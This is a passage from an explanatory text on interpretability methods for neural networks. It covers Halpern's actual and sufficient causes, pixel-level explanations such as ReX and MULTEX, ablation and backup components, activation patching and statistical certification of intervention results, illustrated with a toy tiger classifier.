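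The suggested intervention is to edit a claim about a state's role, reconstruct an activation from each version of the text, and steer the model with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment. This would take fairly little compute, but it tests what the edited text can make the model do, not what the original activation was doing. Steering Opus towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" even if it had not planned any rhyme. Removing the "rabbit" direction without adding another animal would be a better test of whether Opus had planned "rabbit". Similarly, in the Dallas study, inhibiting the "Dallas" features without adding another place weakened the "Texas" features and stopped Haiku from answering "Austin".

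## One classification with several sufficient causes

Inhibiting the "Dallas" features changed Haiku's answer, but a component can also help produce an output that would stay the same without it. This happens in the toy network on input A, which has full stripes and nothing round. Units h and g each have an activation of 1, and the network outputs "tiger" because their sum is at least 1.

| Units set to 0 on input A | h | g | Logit | Output |
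|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | tiger |
| h | 0 | 1 | 1 | tiger |
| g | 1 | 0 | 1 | tiger |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tiger |

Philosophers call this overdetermination: an outcome has several causes at once, and each would have been enough without the others.

### Halpern's test for an actual cause

An actual cause is what brought about one particular event. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, set out a definition that Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. One or more facts are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

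1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Giving the facts other values would have prevented the outcome. The test may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller selection of these facts passes the same test.

The stripes, s = 1, meet all three conditions. The stripes and the label were both present, setting s to 0 would have brought both units to 0, and a single fact has no smaller part. So s = 1 is an actual cause of "tiger".

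The activation h = 1 fails the second condition because g = 1 is enough to produce the label. Unit g doesn't depend on h, so it stays at 1 when h is set to 0, whether or not the test holds g fixed. Setting both h and g to 0 removes the label, but setting only one of them to 0 does not. The pair "h = 1 and g = 1" is therefore an actual cause, and h = 1 is only part of it. On the faintly striped ball, where g is 0, h = 1 is a cause by itself.

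Holding other variables fixed matters when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the outcome didn't depend on her throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause.

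Earlier versions of the definition also allowed the test to change other variables from their actual values. An experimenter could then set g to 0 first, and h = 1 by itself would count as a cause on input A. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified version because it avoids known problems with backups and spurious causes and is less complex to compute.

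### Enough for the label

Although h = 1 isn't an actual cause of "tiger", it is a sufficient cause. Halpern defines a sufficient cause as a set of facts that occurred, that include at least part of an actual cause, and that would bring about the outcome in every context, again with nothing superfluous. The contexts here are the possible values of s and r. If an experimenter fixes h at 1, the sum is at least 1 in every context, because g is never negative. Likewise, g = 1 is a sufficient cause.

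In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a candidate needs only one of three votes to win. If two people vote for the candidate, neither vote alone is an actual cause of the victory, but the two together are. Each vote still explains the victory in Halpern's sense, because it would have been enough however the others voted. Some researchers had used a stricter rule that an explanation must contain a complete actual cause in every context. Under that rule, the only explanation of a victory is that all three people voted for the candidate, which Chockler and Halpern find unintuitive.

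Both approaches are useful for input A, because either unit alone was enough for the label, but removing the label requires knowing about the pair.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, also use a measure called the degree of responsibility, which equals 1/k, where k is the number of facts in the smallest actual cause that includes the given fact. On input A, the stripes have a responsibility of 1, and h = 1 and g = 1 have 1/2 each. The measure reflects how many facts would have to change and ignores how much each one adds to the logit. On a fully striped ball, h contributes 2 of the 3 points in the logit and g contributes 1, yet their responsibilities are again 1/2 each.

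### Searching for a small sufficient set of pixels

These definitions also apply to real image classifiers. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats each pixel as a switch that is either on (visible) or off (masked with another value, such as black). The outcome is whether the network still gives the original label as its top answer. An explanation is a set of pixels that keeps the label when all other pixels are masked, and contains no smaller set with the same effect.

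Finding such a set exactly would take far too much computation, so their tool, ReX, approximates it:

1. Divide the picture into regions and run the network with different combinations of them masked.
2. Estimate each region's responsibility from the smallest combination that removes the label and needs that region.
3. Discard the regions with low responsibility, divide the others further and repeat.
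4. Rank the pixels by responsibility. Starting from a fully masked picture, reveal them in that order until the label returns.

Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" as long as the quarter with the head or the quarter with the tail is visible. Masking either quarter alone leaves the label unchanged, but masking both removes it, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. The other two quarters have a responsibility of 0, and the search discards them.

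The explanations that ReX finds cover 3–5% of the image on average, and one for a ladybug covers less than 1%. ReX tests each set of pixels on the network itself, so the set is sufficient for the classification under the chosen masking, although a smaller one may exist. The search needs only the network's outputs, not its weights or gradients.

The method assumes that pixels don't affect one another. This holds for photographs. A cat's ear usually has an eye near it, but covering the ear doesn't change the pixels of the eye. The assumption fails for many tables of data. Changing a loan applicant's income, for example, also changes the debt-to-income ratio. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* applies Halpern's definition to inputs that affect one another.

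### A tennis player's shorts

In the cat example, ReX might reveal enough of the head to restore the label without ever showing the tail. The 2023 paper therefore introduces MULTEX, a tool that uses the same ranking to find several explanations of one image.

One of its examples is a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". Chockler and colleagues found three small sets of pixels that were each sufficient for the label. Two include part of the racket, and the network assigns the label to each with a confidence of about 0.23. The third shows part of the player's shorts, and the confidence is 0.25. A tool that stopped after one explanation might have shown only the racket, and the user would not have learned that the network may rely on a false cue, as the horse classifier did with the copyright tag.

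The result shows that the shorts can produce the label when everything else is masked, but not how much they matter in the full photograph. Painting out only the racket would be a better test. If the label stays "racket", something else in the photograph is enough to produce it, and painting out the shorts as well would show whether they are the cause.

Even MULTEX can't be expected to list every explanation, because there can be exponentially many, and the paper proves that finding a second explanation is in general no easier than finding the first.

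### Necessary and complete explanations

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds tests that remove pixels from an otherwise intact image. The table shows the same tests applied to the units of the toy network.

| Kind of explanation | Test | Units on input A |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Keep only this set, and the label stays | h alone, or g alone |
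| Necessary | Remove only this set, and the label changes | h and g together |
| Complete | The set passes both tests | h and g together |

In each case, no smaller part of the set may pass. (Kelly and Chockler follow a convention by which part of a cause is also a cause, so in their terms h = 1 would be a cause of "tiger".)

They also define a 1-complete explanation as a complete explanation that the network classifies with the same confidence as the original image. They call the pixels that bring a complete explanation to that confidence "adjustment pixels".

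The experiments used three networks and three collections of photographs. Kelly and Chockler tried pixel rankings from ReX, Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses to altered copies of an image.

| Source of the ranking | Average sufficient set | Average 1-complete set |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% of the image | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | Varies greatly between networks | 59% |

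About 4% of an image can be enough for the label, while reproducing the original confidence takes about half of the image. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence on the sufficient set alone was only 0.04. On the complete set, it was 0.757. Adding more pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.6, and the resulting set covered 82% of the image.

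After a complete set was removed, the network labelled a ladybug "leaf beetle" and a colobus monkey "guenon", another kind of monkey. In the monkey's case, the removed pixels seem to explain why the network chose one species rather than another, but not why it recognised a monkey at all.

A sufficient set may also stop being sufficient when more of the image is visible. ResNet50 labelled one small set of pixels "ladybug", but revealing a few more pixels (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. ResNet50 labelled the whole photograph "ladybug" again. This can't happen with stripes and roundness in the toy network, because adding either one never lowers the logit. For real classifiers, calling a set of pixels "sufficient" therefore requires specifying what happens to the rest of the picture.

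### Components that take over

Ablating one component in a network can change what the others do. For example, if unit g in the toy network is replaced with a backup unit, b = ReLU(2s − 1 − h), then h suppresses b, so ablating h can increase b's activation.

| Test on input A | h | b | Logit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 1 | tiger |
| Set h to 0 and let b respond | 0 | 1 | 1 | tiger |
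| Set h to 0 and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tiger |

Ordinary ablation of h changes neither the label nor the logit, although h produced the whole logit in the original run. Halpern's definition correctly counts h = 1 as an actual cause, because it allows us to hold b at its actual value of 0, and removing h then removes the label. Unit h corresponds to Suzy and unit b to Billy.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in language models. GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads help supply the name, and when researchers ablate them, "backup heads" partly replace them. In the "Hydra effect", later parts of a model compensate for an ablated layer. The self-repair that Gandelsman and colleagues found in CLIP is another example of such compensation.

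Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that testing single components therefore systematically misses causes. When a component has a backup, Mueller expects simple ablation to find the main component and miss the backup. That seems true only if the backup compensates for only part of the loss. In the table, the backup compensates fully, so ablating one unit at a time would find neither.

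Overdetermination could be harder to detect, because no unit changes its behaviour when another is removed. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, and either one alone brings it close to its maximum. Ablating one of them has almost no effect on the third. Mueller worries that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case ablation would miss some kinds of causes more often than others.

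However, Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated this kind of full redundancy in a large language model. The contributions of similar components usually add up, so removing one measurably changes the logits, as it does on input A. Researchers can still miss such a component if they discard all components with effects below some threshold.

Ablating components in groups would find more of the missing causes, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests building groups step by step, and activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Activating h on a plain ball produces "tiger", so activation identifies h as a cause even though ablating h on input A leaves the label unchanged.

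### A chain of causes can break

Mueller also warns against joining separately tested causal links into one explanation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes her duck, and ducking saves her life. But the boulder didn't save her life, because she would have lived if it had never moved. Similarly, an input property may raise a unit's activation, and that activation may raise a logit, yet removing the property may leave the logit unchanged because the property also lowers the logit by another route.

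Discarding every component with no measurable effect on the output can leave a unit's activation unexplained. One study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, traced how it continues numbered lists. The resulting diagram contained a learned feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that led to it. Mueller repeated the analysis, but measured effects on the feature's own activation instead of the model's output. This revealed features for particular numbers, which led to features for series of numbers and then to features for increasing series.

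### Moving an activation between two runs

Huang and colleagues' swaps between sentences are an example of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. In Mueller's example, "The manager" takes the verb "is" and "The managers" takes "are". Researchers run the model on "The manager" with one neuron set to its activation from "The managers", and measure how much this changes the difference between the logits for "are" and "is".

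The two openings differ only in number, so the test is specific to that difference. If the neuron responds to the subject's number and affects the verb, the patch should make "are" more likely. If it responds only to the topic of management, its activation is probably similar in both runs, so the patch should do little.

Whether patching unit h changes the label depends on the direction of the patch. Unit h is 1 on input A and 0 on the plain ball. Copying the ball's value into the run on A leaves g at 1, so the output is still "tiger". Copying A's value into the run on the ball gives a logit of 1 + 0, which changes the output to "tiger". So h = 1 is not necessary for the label "tiger" on A, but it is sufficient for that label on the ball.

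*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends ablation as the test of necessity and patching of the second kind as the test of sufficiency. It defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active. A patch tests something slightly different, because the remaining components stay active at the values they have on the other input. Researchers should therefore report which other input they used.

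A successful patch also doesn't show that no other component could have had the same effect. Changing the activations in one layer may make a model refuse a harmful request it had complied with, but Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the layer is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the change would work on other requests.

### Zero, average or borrowed activations

When there is no natural second input, researchers must choose a replacement value, and the choice can determine the result. The average in the following table is taken over the four inputs used to introduce the toy network, on which h was 1, 2, 1 and 0.

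| Replacement for h on input A | New value of h | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Average over the four inputs | 1 | 2 |
| Value from the fully striped ball | 2 | 3 |
| Value from the plain ball | 0 | 1 |

The original logit is 2, so h seems to contribute 1, 0 or −1 points. All three results are correct, because each compares h's activation with a different alternative. The average equals h's value on A, so the comparison with the average shows only that h was no more active than usual.

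Setting an activation to zero is reasonable for learned features that are usually zero, but according to Mueller, researchers don't generally consider it principled for other components, some of which may never be close to zero.

An average can be just as unusual. Mueller describes a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a state that no input produces.

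Copying the activation from a randomly chosen input, which researchers call resampling, guarantees a value that the component does produce. Results vary with the input chosen, so researchers usually need to sample many inputs. The copied value may also be incompatible with the other activations in the run. In the toy network, g reaches 1 only if s is 1, and then h is at least 1. So h = 0 and g = 1 never occur together, although 0 is an ordinary value for h. This causes no problem in the toy network, because the logit is a simple sum. In a real network, later layers may respond to an impossible combination in ways unrelated to their normal behaviour.

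The same concern applies to the masked photographs. A few patches on a black background look unlike nearly all of a typical classifier's training images, so the label it gives them partly reflects how it handles unusual images.

### Agreement and validity

Some researchers want to make such interventions normal for the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, work at the company Guide Labs and call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions:

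- Agreement: the scores predict the measured effects of interventions to within a stated margin.
- Validity: the model's training covered the kinds of altered states that the interventions produce.

On input A, h contributes 1 to the logit, so setting h to 0 should lower the logit by 1. The logit does fall by 1, so the attribution matches the intervention. But the test isn't valid by this definition unless training included states such as h = 0 with g = 1. If backup unit b replaces g, the attribution also stops matching the intervention, because the logit doesn't fall.

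Guide Labs built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. The model learned to restore masked words during training, so inputs with masked words resemble its training data. It also computes each logit as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, plus a remainder. The company reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

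The definition gives a clear reason to distrust some popular tests, but agreement and validity don't establish that a concept's label is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a component labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The attribution might perfectly predict the effect of changing the component even though the label leaves out half of what the component represents. Their approach also requires control over training, so researchers can't apply it to a finished model without training it further. For such a model, they can at least use activations from a very similar input.

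### How sure a test can be

Interventions also give variable results, and researchers often report only an average. They may check results as they come in and stop when the evidence looks good, which makes ordinary margins of error too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes margins that remain valid however often researchers check and whenever they stop. Researchers first have to state which inputs and interventions the claim covers.

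For activation patching, the score is the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched result − altered result) / (original result − altered result)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. When input A is the original and the plain ball is the altered input, the original has a logit of 2 and the altered input has a logit of 0. Copying h from A into the run on the ball gives a logit of 1, so the recovery is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0.5.

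Asiaee tested the method on GPT-2 with sentences about Mary and John. Restoring the activations of three attention heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour on average, while restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. About 100 tests were enough to certify an average of at least 90% in both cases. This is good evidence that the three heads are nearly sufficient under these conditions. It doesn't show that the other ten do nothing, since heads with overlapping roles would produce the same results.

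Another experiment shows that the result of a comparison can depend heavily on the choice of interventions. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it. Each test swapped the same activations between two images in both networks and checked whether their answers still matched. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version matched the original in 99% of tests. At 50%, it matched in only 69%, and none of the versions could be certified at 90%. Anyone claiming that the simplified network "works like" the original therefore needs to specify the size of the changes.

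Asiaee points out that the method makes an estimate more reliable but can't show that the researcher is measuring the right thing. An average also doesn't show the result for each case. A mean recovery of 96% could mean that every sentence recovers about 96%, or that a few recover nothing.

### Evidence for one classification

A causal explanation of one classification needs several kinds of evidence. The table lists them for input A, where every answer can be worked out from the formulas, and for the apple that CLIP classified as "iPod" because of a paper label.

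| Evidence | Input A | The labelled apple |
|---|---|---|
| A stated contrast | "Tiger" rather than "not tiger" | "iPod" rather than a kind of apple |
| The property of the input | Full stripes rather than none | The word "iPod" rather than blank paper |
| The path through the units | Stripes raise h and g, which each add 1 to the logit | Units or attention heads that respond differently to the two papers and affect the logits |
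| Necessity and sufficiency | Either unit is enough, and only removing both changes the label | Patches between the two runs, in both directions |
| Realistic interventions | Changing s gives another possible input | Photographs of the same apple with each paper |
| Tests of rival explanations | Changing r leaves the label in place | Other words, the word without the paper, and other groups of units |
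| A stated range of inputs | "Tiger" whenever 4s + r is at least 3 | This photograph, until researchers test others |

Some purposes require only part of the list. Comparing paired photographs of moles showed that ink changed the diagnosis, and this didn't require tracing any units. That result is enough for a hospital deciding whether to photograph marked skin. An engineer who wants to repair the network also needs to know the path through it from the ink to the diagnosis.

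For the apple, researchers could start with the attention heads that Hufe and colleagues linked to written words. They could give these heads their activations from the photograph with blank paper and measure how far the "iPod" logit falls relative to the logit for the apple. They should do this once with later components free to respond and once with those components held at their original values. A larger fall in the second test would suggest that later components had compensated in the first.

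Researchers should repeat the test on other heads for comparison, and also patch the chosen heads with activations from a photograph in which the piece of paper has a different word on it. If the heads carry the word itself, rather than just a signal that text is present, CLIP's answer should move towards the new word.

The explanation for the same image can change with the range of inputs considered. Chockler and Halpern discuss a brain-scan classifier that outputs "no tumour". In the general population, almost every scan gets this output, so a single healthy-looking pixel could appear nearly sufficient for it. They recommend using scans from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring sufficiency with a probability very close to 1. A good explanation would then have to include pixels from all the places where a tumour is likely to be.
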